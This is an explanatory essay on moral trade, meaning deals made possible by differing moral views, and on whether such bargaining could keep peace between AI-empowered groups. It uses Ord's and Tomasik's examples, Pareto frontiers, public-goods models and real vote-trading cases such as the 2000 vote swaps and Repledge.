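# Moral trade as a basis for peace between groups with different values

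## What is moral trade, and why might it keep the peace between groups that disagree?

Moral trade is exchange that is worthwhile because the parties hold different moral views. Ordinary trade depends on differences in what people own, need or like. For example, two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch can both eat better by swapping. In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord observed that people also differ about right and wrong, and that this too allows deals that both sides judge an improvement. Ord had friends, voters and charity donors in mind, but later writers have applied the idea to the much larger problem of how groups with conflicting ideals and very powerful artificial intelligence might live alongside one another without war.

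Ord's first example is a deal between two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because the modern meat industry makes animals suffer. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries, and he thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty. Either can end the deal at any time, and since they trust each other, they just check in once a year. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to poverty charities and would not have given 1 percent for that cause alone, but in return for the extra money she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. Paul, who already enjoys many vegetarian dishes, gives up a convenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to the poor.

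Victoria and Paul care about different things, but neither is working against the other. Rebecca and Christopher, colleagues at a technology start-up, are on opposite sides of a gun control bill that Congress is debating. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting the bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity supporting it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts will roughly cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity, so they agree to send the whole $2,000 there instead. The trade can still work if the planned gifts are unequal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could redirect $1,000 each and he could still spend the other $9,000 on the campaign. It can also work if each believes their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then regard the two opposed gifts together as worth $500 to their own cause,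 and should still prefer $2,000 for Oxfam as long as a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". A trade is pure if both parties see the result as morally better. Both examples are pure, although Victoria and Paul each make a small personal sacrifice. A trade is mixed if at least one party gains in some other way. For example, Victoria could pay a stranger to give up meat, in which case she would gain morally and the stranger would gain money.

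The definition depends on what makes the deal possible, so it leaves out some exchanges that do moral good. Suppose the directors of two charities swap a car for a website redesign. Both may think the swap makes the world better, and they may hold quite different moral views, but Ord counts it as regular trade because their different needs explain it. On the other hand, two people with the same moral theory can sometimes make a moral trade. Mary and Susan may both believe that a person owes special care to her own family. That belief gives them different families to care for, so each has something to offer the other.

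### The default and the gains from trade

Each party decides whether a deal is worth making by comparing it with the default, which is what would happen without the deal. A change is a Pareto improvement if at least one party considers it better and none considers it worse. The gains from trade are how much better each party considers the deal than the default.

Ord plots the options as points on a graph, with one axis for each moral view. A table can show the same information for Rebecca and Christopher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each scores a $1,000 donation to their own campaign as +10, to the opposing campaign as −10, and to Oxfam as +4.

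| Where the money goes | Rebecca's view | Christopher's view | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: $1,000 to each campaign | 0 | 0 | |
| $500 to each campaign, $1,000 to Oxfam | 4 | 4 | Both prefer it to the default |
| $2,000 to Oxfam | 8 | 8 | Both prefer it to the default |
| $200 to gun rights, $1,800 to Oxfam | 9.2 | 5.2 | Both prefer it to the default |
| $1,000 to gun rights, $1,000 to Oxfam | 14 | −6 | Christopher refuses |
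| $1,000 to gun control, $1,000 to Oxfam | −6 | 14 | Rebecca refuses |

Economists call an option Pareto optimal when no other available option is better by one view and at least as good by the other. Sending everything to Oxfam is Pareto optimal, and so are the two lopsided options at the bottom of the table. But each lopsided option leaves one party worse off than under the default, so that party will refuse it if free to walk away. Both parties would accept splitting the money between Oxfam and the campaigns if nothing else were on offer, but the split is not Pareto optimal, because both do better by sending everything to Oxfam.

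That still leaves a range of acceptable deals. On these numbers, Rebecca could hold back about $571 for gun rights before Christopher would do better without a deal, and Christopher could do the same in reverse. Where they settle depends on how they negotiate, and Ord notes that they may lose a considerable part of the possible gain in negotiating. Adding up the columns would not settle it either, because Rebecca's 8 and Christopher's 8 are on separate scales, and Ord sees no clear way to convert one moral view's gains into another's.

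Sometimes no single option is better for both sides than carrying on as they are. Ord imagines two people who could achieve more on a Sunday afternoon by working together, but each thinks helping with the other's project is slightly worse than working alone. If they have the chance every week, they can alternate between projects. If they have it only once, they can toss a coin to choose the project, or the person whose project is chosen can redirect some charitable giving to a cause the other prefers. In Ord's example, the redirected donation is better than the coin toss according to both people's moral views. So a refused offer is only weak evidence that no deal exists.

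### A guardian or a bargain

Rebecca and Christopher bargain inside a country that has courts, and neither could destroy the other if the talks broke down. AI-empowered groups, meaning states, companies, movements or communities whose power rests largely on advanced AI, might have no courts to turn to and might be able to destroy one another. These groups would disagree about what a good future contains. None of them would have settled what it would value after long thought, so each may later regret some of what it now wants. This period of unfinished reflection could be long. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, introduces the essay *How long is the long reflection?* (November 2026) by saying that AI can speed up learning "but it cannot speed up becoming". Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues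 that we can't count on the groups agreeing even at the end of this period.

Trade between groups can keep the peace only where more than one group still has power, and it is uncertain whether that will be the case. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists things that might happen once somebody builds AGI (AI with general abilities on a par with a human's), such as competitors soon catching up or an AI with its own goals taking over. Torges warns in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026) that unconstrained control of sufficiently powerful AI could give one person or a small group a decisive advantage.

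One way to handle the danger is to put a single guardian in charge of keeping order. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill have promoted what they call the long reflection, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a stable state in which people are safe from calamity and debate what the most flourishing society would be. Something has to keep them safe in the meantime. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human, that would keep the peace, otherwise interfere little, and leave the largest questions for later.

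The appeal of a guardian is that if nobody can attack, nobody needs to strike first or bargain for survival while still making up their mind. But everyone would then depend on the guardian and whoever built it, since no rival would be strong enough to resist if its design were flawed. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, objects that small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing this for centuries would take global coordination far more intrusive than preventing a nuclear war would. Goldstein and Salib (2026) raise a related worry in *Liberalism Forever*. At 3 percent annual growth, economic output would be about 360 times larger in 200 years, so a 200-year pause to prepare for such change would have to hold back even modest growth. These objections apply most to a guardian that freezes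 change. They apply much less to one that only stops violence, but the groups would then still need to bargain over everything else.

The alternative, which Goldstein and Salib lean toward, is to leave power divided and rely on bargaining from the start. They think that elections, legislatures, rights and markets already help people with conflicting values to compromise, and they see no obvious reason why the members of a plural society would agree to hand uncontested military and economic dominance to one institution. They add that no entity has ever held such dominance. That last point is weaker than it sounds, because the fear concerns a technology without precedent. Elections and enforceable rights also depend on a legal order that binds everyone, and AI-empowered groups may have no such order above them.

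Relying on a guardian and dividing power can both go wrong. *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* contrasts a future in which a narrow actor captures humanity's ability to steer its course with one in which competition that nobody controls erodes that ability. A guardian could lead to the first and divided power to the second, though the hope is that groups able to strike bargains could limit the erosion.

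### Why dealing might beat fighting

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik argues that agents with different values who compete for power may each do better, in expectation, by compromising than by fighting for winner-takes-all. Suppose a war between two equally matched groups would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake. Each has an even chance of winning the remaining four-fifths, so each can expect 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, while splitting them evenly without a war gives each 50 percent. When the groups have different values, peace can be worth far more than the resources it saves. Forethought imagines one group that wants a good society of a familiar kind and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, each gets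 nearly everything it hoped for. Groups in that position have good reason to let each other exist, even if they still disagree about morality.

Only part of this is moral trade in Ord's sense. Two warlords who want the same valley for the same purpose also save lives and money by dividing it, whatever their moral views. When the two sides' moral views differ, trade can bring them gains beyond those of the truce, so whoever breaks the truce loses more. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that agreements between major powers to share resources could also leave the future more morally diverse than it would be under one dominant power. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively favours spreading power fairly widely because this leaves more gains from trade. The resulting peace would be what the philosopher John Rawls called a modus vivendi,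 an arrangement that each side keeps because it serves its own aims under present conditions.

Moral trade can keep the peace only if there are gains to share, and some pairs of values offer few. Forethought considers large mutual gains especially unlikely between groups that each want unlimited resources for incompatible uses. People must also be willing to accept a deal that benefits them, and often they are not. In the ultimatum game, a standard experiment, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *Meet the Players*, a book chapter on cooperation among people and machines with lasting differences in values, notes that players often reject a very unequal split, even though refusing costs them money. People may also refuse to trade something they consider sacred, whatever they are offered.

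The parties must also be able to check and keep their bargains. In the table, each colleague does best if the other gives to Oxfam while they quietly keep funding their own campaign. Ord therefore says each side needs confidence that the other is doing what it agreed to do and would not have done so anyway. Between armed groups, doubt can lead to war. *Meet the Players* describes a Hobbesian trap, in which one side expects an attack and considers striking first, the other foresees this and moves to weaken it sooner, and they end up in a war both would have preferred to avoid.

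Weak parties need some protection too. If a group expects to lose a war badly, a stronger neighbour can offer it very little and still leave it better off than fighting would. A group with nothing to offer may get no deal at all. Ord concedes that moral trade guarantees an improvement only in the view of those who make the trade, so a bargain between two powers can satisfy both of them and ruin someone who had no say in it.

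Finally, moral trade needs some way to limit threats. Forethought describes Alice, who is indifferent to animals, and Bob, who cares about them deeply. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. If Bob believes her, he would rather hand over the resources than see the threat carried out. Both sides then prefer the exchange to the alternative, as in any other trade, but Alice has deliberately made that alternative worse. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he is likely to think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

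## When do groups with different values gain from a deal?

Tomasik considers two ideologies competing to control the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve the Earth's ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side is racing to build the first AGI, and the winner will be able to impose its values on everything. Each side scores complete victory as 100 and defeat as 0, so with even odds, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

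The welfarists could instead offer to remove only 60 percent of the wild animals that suffer. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on, and keep some of every species. They could also supply robot animals, or simulations of wildlife that leave out the suffering. Tomasik supposes that the ecologists would find this about 60 percent as good as victory. Each side would then be certain of getting about 60 percent of the value of victory, instead of having an even chance of all or nothing.

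The gain comes from choosing which animals to remove. If the ecologists valued every animal equally and accepted no substitutes, losing 60 percent of the animals would leave them with a score of 40, and they would do better to take their chances in the race. Some ecologists may have such values. Tomasik mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who is glad to know there are predators in his woods and would be less satisfied with "robot beasties".

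The two sides also need compatible expectations about who would win. If each believed it had a 70 percent chance, each would expect 70 from the race and turn down 60. Tomasik suggests that such disagreements may be one reason animals fight over prizes they could divide. AI-empowered groups might disagree even more, because they would be relying on weapons never before used in a war.

### The shape of the frontier

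The table below shows the best compromises open to the ecologists and the welfarists. The ecologists' score is 100 − w²/100, where w is the welfarists' score, a formula Tomasik chose for illustration. The last column shows the ecologists' expected score from a race whose odds give the welfarists an expected score equal to the one in the first column.

| Welfarists' score | Ecologists' score in the best compromise | Ecologists' expected score from a race |
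|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 96 | 80 |
| 40 | 84 | 60 |
| 60 | 64 | 40 |
| 80 | 36 | 20 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Economists call the line through the best compromises the Pareto frontier. On a graph, this frontier bows outward, above the straight line that represents the race, because each side can meet its most important concerns first. Raising the welfarists from 0 to 20 takes only 4 points from the ecologists, who would hardly miss the animals involved, but raising the welfarists from 80 to 100 takes 36. With this formula, each side could have about 62 points.

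Both groups can gain from a deal even when the odds are uneven. If the welfarists have a one-in-five chance of winning, the race is worth 20 to them and 80 to the ecologists. A compromise worth 30 to the welfarists and 91 to the ecologists is better for both than the race. So are other points on the frontier, and the choice among them depends on the groups' bargaining power.

These gains disappear when the frontier is straight. Suppose one party wants to turn the universe into paperclips, the other wants to turn it into staples, and each values every additional one as much as the last. The paperclip maker is twice as powerful, so it has a two-thirds chance of winning everything in a war. It values that chance exactly as much as a guaranteed two-thirds of the universe, and the staple maker likewise values its one-third chance as much as a guaranteed third. They therefore gain nothing by sharing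 except avoiding the losses of a war.

A frontier can also bow inward. Tomasik imagines an agent who values a happy brain in proportion to the square of its size. If M is all the matter within reach, one brain made from all of it is worth M². A 50% chance of making that brain is worth M²/2, but a guaranteed half of the matter is worth only (M/2)², or M²/4, so the agent prefers the gamble.

This agent would give up an even chance of getting all the matter only in exchange for a guaranteed share of about 71 percent. An equally strong rival who wanted matter without limit would not settle for the remaining 29 percent. But a rival who needed only 1 percent could still make a peaceful deal, because 99 percent of the matter would give the agent 98 percent of the value it wanted. Tomasik thinks agents with increasing returns are rare, though he advises caution about the possibility.

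### Lotteries and side payments

An agent that prefers a gamble can get one without a war, since two groups could draw lots for the whole prize and lose nothing to fighting, provided the loser would accept the result. Ord uses lotteries to solve a milder problem, in which the two people are deciding whether to team up on a Sunday afternoon. Suppose these two, Ana and Joel, score their options with the invented numbers that follow.

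| Plan | Ana's view | Joel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Default: each works alone | 10 | 10 |
| Both work on Ana's project | 18 | 8 |
| Both work on Joel's project | 8 | 18 |
| A coin toss decides the project | 13 | 13 |
| Both work on Joel's project, and he redirects $300 to a charity Ana prefers | 14 | 15 |

Neither would agree to work on the other's project for certain. But if both are risk neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble by its average result, they should both accept a coin toss to choose the project. The coin doesn't have to be fair, since any lottery that gives Ana's project between a 20 and an 80 percent chance is worth more than 10 to both of them. On Ord's graph, these lotteries form a straight line between the two projects, which becomes a curve if either person is not risk neutral.

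The side payment in the last row is better still, assuming that every $100 Joel redirects gains 2 points by Ana's values and loses 1 point by his own. If the money mattered more to Joel than to Ana, they could both work on Ana's project instead, and she would redirect some of her donations to a charity he prefers. Because they can choose who pays, Ord expects side payments to beat lotteries unless the value of each extra dollar changes sharply as the payment grows.

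The same methods could help groups that disagree about something they cannot divide, such as control of a particular site. The group that gets the site could give the other money, territory or computing power in return.

### What groups can offer each other

Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, list several differences that would still make trade worthwhile in a very advanced society. One is that groups may want different resources. Some might want star systems with habitable rocky planets, while others might want to protect the most beautiful regions of space. Tomasik gives the example of paperclip makers, who need planets for their iron and carbon, and a group that needs energy from stars to simulate flourishing minds. If both are risk neutral, each can treat its chance of winning as a share of all the planets and stars, then trade the resource it needs less for the one it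 needs more.

Groups may also differ in where and when they want resources. A group attached to our solar system loses little by giving up distant galaxies to a group that does not mind where its resources are. A group that wants to help people who are alive now will give up more for early access than a group that is content to wait. These exchanges meet Ord's definition of moral trade when the groups' needs differ because their moral views do, even if the exchanges look like ordinary commerce.

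Groups can also gain from a deal when they differ in how much risk they tolerate. For example, even an advanced society might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy, so a group that tolerates risk could take the uncertain claims and leave the safe ones to others. Tomasik compares such deals to insurance. An egoist who wants only one immortal copy of herself would gladly trade a small chance of controlling the universe for a guarantee of that copy. Only one side needs to dislike risk, just as insurance customers mind losing a few million dollars much more than the insurance company does. Some of these deals are possible only while the outcome is still uncertain. Forethought mostly imagines groups bargaining before space is widely settled, when they would be trading claims and options on resources that nobody had yet reached.

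Often one group can make a concession that matters little to it but a lot to another group. Tomasik supposes that many groups want to run computer programs that happen to contain suffering. A group devoted to preventing suffering could give up some stars and planets, and in return the others would use programs that need slightly more resources but contain no suffering. Forethought similarly expects that a minority who care about digital beings could greatly improve how those beings are treated, as long as this requires little sacrifice from the majority.

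Forethought expects differing predictions to become a weaker reason for trade. Investors now buy and sell partly because they disagree about what will happen, and advice from superintelligent AI might reduce that disagreement. But people can still disagree about values even when they all accept the same predictions.

Two groups can also gain from a deal to produce a hybrid good, which is a single use of resources that satisfies both value systems. For example, if hedonists care only about bliss and another group cares mainly about wisdom, they might agree to build one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Each group might then get more of what it values than it would from using half the resources alone.

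Even the paperclip and staple makers can gain from a deal if they can make a hybrid good. Tomasik imagines a staple with room for paperclips inside. Suppose, with invented numbers, that resources spent on these staples also yield half as many paperclips as they would if spent only on paperclips. If the staple maker's share of resources rises from a third to 40 percent, it gets more staples. The paperclip maker's share falls from two-thirds to 60 percent, but the paperclips inside the staples raise its total to 80 percent of what it could make with all the resources. Both are better off, even though each still wants as much as it can get.

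### When each side always wants more

A group has linear values if, in its view, doubling the resources always doubles the good they achieve. It has diminishing values if each extra unit adds less good than the one before. This difference greatly affects how much two groups can gain from each other.

Forethought imagines two people with linear values who each control a galaxy. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. Without a deal, the first would fill their galaxy with bliss and the second would fill theirs with perfectly free people. With a deal, they could make both galaxies blissful and free. But even if each person considered this combination 99.999 percent as good as their ideal, the deal would only about double the value each gets. For a hundred such owners to gain a hundredfold, they would need a hybrid good that was nearly ideal under all hundred value systems, and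 Forethought doubts that one would usually exist.

Trade can at most double what each side gets when the two start with equal shares. If one side held 1 percent of the resources, a perfect hybrid good could in principle give it a hundred times as much, but its partner would gain only about 1 percent. A powerful group with linear values may therefore see little reason to trade. These gains can be compared without a common scale for pleasure and freedom. Forethought suggests asking how many extra resources each side would have needed to do as well without trading.

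Groups with diminishing values can gain far more. Suppose the egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself has a one-in-a-million chance of winning control of everything. A reliable deal that guarantees the copy makes her almost a million times more likely to get it, and takes almost nothing from the other side on a cosmic scale. Tomasik makes the same point about people who mainly want humanity to survive.

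It is hard to say which kind of values powerful groups would have. Forethought thinks that linear values could become more important as people grow richer, because people would soon satisfy the wants with quickly diminishing returns and spend the rest of their wealth on wants without them. These wants could be selfish. For example, a person might consider 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as good as 1,000. People with diminishing values might also trade away distant, risky resources for safe ones nearby, leaving them with a small share of the total. If so, much of the universe would belong to groups that have relatively little to gain from trading with one another in pairs. But Forethought is very uncertain about what people would want in the long run, and groups still reflecting on their values could hardly be sure either.

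Groups with similar values can find it harder to trade with each other than with a group whose values are very different. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same resources for incompatible purposes, and neither thinks it is possible to worship both gods at once. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia. Two groups of utilitarians could be in the same position as Annie and Bob if they agreed that only pleasure matters but disagreed about which experiences are most pleasant and what kind of brain best produces them.

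Groups may also have little to gain because they nearly agree. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) imagines two equally matched superpowers, one of which cares slightly more about suffering. The amount of suffering would be X if that superpower controlled the future and 1.02X if its rival did. A race would lead to 1.01X on average. The essay assumes that a compromise would reduce this to 1.009X, an improvement of about one part in a thousand. These figures are deliberately conservative. The gain is small because whichever superpower loses the race still gets a future close to the one it wanted. A small gain from trade is much more worrying for peace between Annie and Bob, because Annie could lose everything she cares about to Bob.

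### Things that many people want a little

Forethought's more hopeful argument is about deals among many people. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Poverty relief is a standard example. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did, but would not give as much without that assurance.

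In Forethought's model, a million people each own a distant galaxy. A person can fill hers with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy and flourishing civilisations. Everyone has linear values, and each person values her own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good. If they act alone, each chooses simulations and gets the value of one galaxy used as she likes. If they all agree to produce the shared good, everyone gets the benefit of a million galaxies, each worth a thousandth as much to her. This is a thousandfold gain, whereas a hybrid good could at most double the value for two people.

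Forethought counts this as moral trade. It fits Ord's definition most easily when the private goods are also moral, for example when each group wants societies that live by its own ideals. If people simply want copies of themselves, the deal depends more on a moral view they share than on one they disagree about.

Forethought also compares three ways of distributing power in a model world with 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend. People buy basic goods such as food and shelter, and value each additional unit less than the one before. They also buy the shared good and simulations of themselves, both of which they value linearly. A dollar spent on simulations is worth 5 billion times as much to a person as a dollar spent on the shared good.

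| Who decides | Basic goods | Private simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

The ruler spends $400 on basic goods, after which another dollar does more for him if spent on simulations. People acting separately reason the same way, so each spends $400 of a $10,000 budget on basic goods and the rest on simulations. When they act together, every dollar one person contributes brings in $10 billion. A dollar contributed is then worth twice as much to her as a dollar spent on simulations, so she also gains by cutting her spending on basic goods to $100.

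In this example, nobody would pay for the shared good if fewer than 5 billion people acted together. Forethought finds it quite plausible that people would value private goods a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and somewhat plausible that the ratio could reach a few billion. The need for so many people to act together is part of the case for spreading power widely. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that AI could instead concentrate power, for instance by moving income from workers to the owners of capital, which would probably leave fewer value systems among the people who shape the future.

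However, people will not always choose the widest group. Forethought considers a nationalist in a world of 10 billion people, a tenth of whom are fellow nationalists. He values his nation's benefit at a hundredth of his private good, and the good that everyone shares at a ten-thousandth. Acting with a billion fellow nationalists multiplies the value of his contribution by 10 million, while acting with all of humanity multiplies it by only 1 million, so he will prefer the national project. Deals of this kind could strengthen the groups that need to live in peace with one another.

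The advantage of acting together also disappears when people prefer to spend a fixed fraction of their money on shared goods, whatever those goods cost. Even a deal that makes the goods ten billion times cheaper will not lead these people to spend more on them. Forethought thinks this describes much behaviour today, since people rarely give a much larger part of their income after learning that charities do more good than they had thought. In its 2025 essay, Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 6 percent of what their wealth could earn in a year, which suggests that people do not simply turn to altruism once they are rich.

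For other preferences, spreading power can reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose everyone wants exactly one unit of private goods. If the world has 1,000 units, a single ruler will keep one and may devote 999 to the shared good. A hundred people will keep one each, leaving at most 900 for the shared good. In Forethought's examples where each extra unit of private goods is worth less than the last but always worth something, many people acting together spend the most on shared goods, a single ruler spends less, and many people acting separately spend the least. If people want nothing in common, or want exactly the same things, they have no such deal to make.

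### Free riders

Even when everyone would benefit from acting together, each person has a reason to stay out. In the example with a million galaxies, suppose one owner fills hers with private simulations while the others keep to the agreement. The other 999,999 galaxies of the shared good are worth almost 1,000 to her, and her own galaxy adds another 1, so she gets about 1,001 instead of the 1,000 she would have had by contributing. Economists call this free-riding, and if every owner does it, each ends up with 1.

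Sellers can sometimes prevent free-riding by shutting out people who do not pay. For example, harbours may once have paid for lighthouses by charging the ships that docked there. But nobody can shut people out of a moral public good, because all they want is for it to exist.

An assurance contract is a promise to contribute that becomes binding only if enough other people make it too. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, because one refusal cancels it. But in a large population somebody is likely to refuse, either irrationally or because the organisers misjudged what that person valued. The organisers could require only 90 percent to sign, but then each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign.

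Forethought works through an example with 1,000 people who each value a dollar spent on a shared good at 1 percent of a dollar spent on a private one. Under the contract, each signer pays $1 toward the shared good if at least 900 people sign. At 900 signatures, everyone gets a benefit worth $9 to them, so the contract is a good deal even for those who pay. But signing benefits a person only if exactly 899 others sign, in which case her signature completes the deal and she gains $8. If 900 or more others sign, she gets the $9 benefit anyway and loses $1 by signing. If fewer than 899 others sign, her choice makes no difference. In one equilibrium (a situation where nobody can do better by changing only their own choice), each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 percent and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. In another equilibrium, nobody signs.

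In a large population, one person's signature is very unlikely to decide whether a contract succeeds, so signing is worthwhile only if the benefits are enormous. Forethought considers 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.001 percent of a private one. A successful contract would give each signer $900 of value for $1, but its chance of success is only 0.001 percent. If they valued the shared good at 0.1 percent, each signer would get $90,000 of value for $1, and the contract would succeed 99 percent of the time. If people's valuation stays the same, a larger population can help, because the benefit grows with the number of contributors.

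Forethought looked at other voluntary schemes and found similar problems. Organisers can pay signers a small sum if the contract fails, but free riders hope the contract will succeed without them. Organisers can also attract donors by matching donations, but someone has to provide the matching money. Repeated rounds, in which people can see who contributed before, might work better, but Forethought has studied them less.

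Advanced technology could make free-riding easier if it let people change their own values. Someone who expected to be asked for a contribution could make herself stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would then leave her out of the contract, and she would keep her money while the others paid for what she used to want. Everyone else would have the same incentive. The organisers could insist on including anyone who had ever cared about the good, but they would have to commit to this before people changed themselves.

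For these reasons, Forethought currently favours spreading power among many people and having one government, or a few, tax them to fund goods they have voted for. A state can do this, but doing it between AI-empowered groups with no authority above them would require something much closer to a world government than to a peace based on bargains.

A small number of groups might manage a deal on their own. Five powers could sign a treaty that takes effect only if all five join, so each would know that refusing would end the deal. They could tax their own members to pay their shares. But each power's contribution would bring in only four others of the same size, so the treaty is worthwhile only if each power values a dollar spent on the shared good more than a fifth as much as a dollar spent on itself.

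## What do existing trades of votes and donations show?

The best-known moral trades take place in legislatures. In Ord's example, an independent senator holds the deciding vote on the government's bills. The senator supports several major bills, and in return the government adopts a policy on the subject the senator cares about most. Political scientists call this logrolling. It takes little trust, because the two sides need to rely on each other only until both have voted.

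Logrolling is moral trade only when the legislators' moral views differ. Two members who trade votes so that each gets a road for their own district are making an ordinary trade. Both kinds of deal work the same way, and both can hurt colleagues who took no part.

### When good trades add up to a bad result

In 1973, William Riker and Steven Brams gave examples of vote trading in which each trade benefited the pair who made it, but the trades together left some committee members worse off and none better off. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (2017) notes that a 1980 laboratory experiment by McKelvey and Ordeshook produced the same effect.

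An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Dana, Eli and Farah sit on a committee, and each proposes two local projects. Every project gives its proposer 3 points, takes 1 point from one colleague and takes 3 from the other. The colleague who loses 1 point from a member's first project loses 3 from the second, and vice versa. Without trades, all six projects lose by two votes to one, and everyone scores 0.

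Dana and Eli then agree to each vote for the one project of the other's on which the voter loses only 1 point. Both projects pass, so Dana and Eli each gain 3 points and lose 1, while Farah loses 3 points from each project. The other two pairs have the same reason to trade.

| Trade | Dana | Eli | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and Eli | +2 | +2 | −6 |
| Dana and Farah | +2 | −6 | +2 |
| Eli and Farah | −6 | +2 | +2 |
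| All three trades | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had traded. Dana can't avoid this loss by refusing to trade, because Eli and Farah will still trade with each other and leave her with −6 instead of −2.

The committee might do better if all three could bargain together. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, proved that vote trading can always reach a stable allocation, meaning a distribution of votes where no further trade would benefit the people making it. If groups of any size can trade, the outcome must also be Pareto optimal. That rules out the last row of the table, since all three members would rather drop the six projects. But a Pareto optimal outcome can still leave a member with a loss, as in the first row, where Farah is 6 points down.

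Laboratory experiments support part of this theory. In Casella and Palfrey's *Trading Votes for Votes* (2021), people's votes moved towards the stable allocations that the theory predicted. An earlier version, a 2017 working paper, reported only weak support for the predicted sequence of trades, so people seem to have reached roughly the expected allocations through different trades.

Whether a group gains from vote trading depends on what its members know and who does the bargaining. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, modelled committee members who trade votes without knowing their partners' preferences, and found that the trades usually harm the group. Casella, Palfrey and Turban studied votes sold for money. They predicted that sales arranged by group leaders would give better results than no trade, but that sales in an open market could give worse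 ones. Their experiments strongly supported both predictions.

### Swapping votes across state lines

In the US presidential election of 2000, ordinary voters began trading votes too. Al Gore and George W. Bush were almost level in the polls, and some supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, preferred Gore to Bush. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the most votes there. A Nader supporter in a swing state such as Florida therefore risked helping Bush by voting for Nader, while a Gore supporter in a safe state such as Massachusetts had almost no influence on the result.

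A Nader supporter in Florida and a Gore supporter in Massachusetts could help each other by swapping votes. The Nader supporter would vote for Gore, and the Gore supporter would vote for Nader. Gore would gain a vote where he needed it, and Nader's national total would stay the same. That total mattered because winning 5 percent of the vote would qualify his party for federal funding.

*Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, describes two websites that arranged these swaps. William Cody opened voteswap2000.com on 26 October 2000, twelve days before the election. Users gave their state and preferred candidate, and the site put suitable pairs in touch by email. It matched 5,041 people in about four days. Then California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened to prosecute the owners, who immediately switched off the matching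 system. The owners of votexchange2000.com heard about the threat and did the same.

Nobody knows how many of the 5,041 voted as they had promised, because the ballot is secret. Users could lie about where they lived, promise their vote to several people, or vote for their own candidate anyway. The Ninth Circuit found no evidence of fraud, but a broken promise would have left no evidence. The swappers did not get the result they wanted. Bush won, and Nader and another minor candidate, Pat Buchanan, together received only 3.1 percent of the national vote.

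The court ruled that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected both the swaps and the systems that arranged them. It found that California had a real interest in preventing fraud, but that this did not justify shutting the systems down completely. The court also distinguished swapping votes from selling them, because someone who sells a vote makes a private profit, while someone who swaps one gets only a slightly better chance of the election result they prefer. In Ord's terms, the court protected a pure moral trade and left the ban on a mixed one in place. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Petition for Rehearing En Banc*, in March 2008 the court refused to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting.

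Vote swapping returned in 2004. Ord reports that sites such as Nader Trader and VotePair let thousands of people post offers during the 2000 and 2004 elections. This suggests demand, but the traders were nearly allies. In the 2000 swaps, for example, both sides preferred Gore to Bush and disagreed mainly about whether Gore or Nader deserved to win.

### Cancelling donations to opposing parties

Repledge was an attempt to arrange trades between real opponents. Eric Zolt, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, planned the website with two colleagues for the 2012 presidential election and called it "Match.com for political opposites" in Nonprofit Quarterly (2012). It was meant to let donors to opposing parties give to charity instead, as Rebecca and Christopher did when they gave to Oxfam rather than to opposing gun campaigns.

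The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, describes the plan in *Advisory Opinion 2015-08* (2015). Supporters of each candidate would pledge money by credit card over one or two weeks, and each would choose a charity. The payment company would put a hold on the money so that nobody could back out. If one candidate's supporters pledged $1,000 and her opponent's pledged $700, charities would get $1,400 and the first candidate would get the remaining $300. Her $300 lead would be the same as without the trade. She would receive 30 percent of each of her supporters' pledges, and the other 70 percent would go to charity.

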